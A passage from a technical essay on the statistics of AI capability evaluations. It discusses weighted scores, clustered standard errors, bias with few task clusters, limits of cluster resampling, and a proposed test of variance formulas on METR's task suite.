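Take the model from the ten-task example that averages 25% on evasion and 75% on exploitation. Its weighted score is 50%, and this formula gives a standard error of 11.2 points, compared with about 15 points if we assume a ρ of 0.5. Part of the gap is a bias. The heavy tasks pull the score towards their own results, so their deviations from it come out too small. If all tasks come from one population, the expected estimate is the true variance multiplied by

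1 − 2ΣW_i³/ΣW_i² + ΣW_i²

With ten equal weights, this is 0.90. With the threat weights it is 0.73, so the standard error is about 14% too small. Unequal weights therefore increase the true variance and also make the usual estimate of it too low.

Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A ten-task suite has even fewer clusters. The normal approximation can be another source of error, even without clustering. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals for 100 independent questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

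Resampling whole clusters doesn't solve this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters by default when an evaluator asks for clustered intervals, and treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster. This is better than resampling individual answers, but it can only reuse the clusters in the data. When Qiu resampled whole sources, 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% of the time with ten. The figure was 53% with two repositories. With one, it was zero because every resample contained the same repository.

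The two evasion tasks have the same problem. If an evaluator resamples evasion and exploitation tasks separately, half of the resamples contain one evasion task twice, and on average the estimated variance from the choice of evasion tasks is half as large as it should be. An estimate of ρ from other tasks or earlier evaluations would avoid this bias.

### Testing unequal attempts and weights directly

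METR's attempts and weights vary too little across tasks to reveal an error in the combined formula. Zhao's comparison shows that weights can change a conclusion, but it doesn't compare a predicted variance with a measured one. Support for using the formulas for unequal attempts and threat weights in AI evaluations therefore still depends on algebra and on evidence from medical trials and household surveys.

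An analyst could test the combined formula directly without any new runs. They could take one model's results on METR's 228 tasks, repeatedly draw ten tasks from different families, discard some attempts at random, assign threat weights, and compare the variance of the weighted scores with the formula's prediction. The finite-pool correction would be small because ten tasks are only about 4% of the pool. To test cases where multiplying the two separate design effects should fail, the analyst could then give the most heavily weighted tasks the fewest attempts, or put most of the weight on tasks that the model rarely completes.
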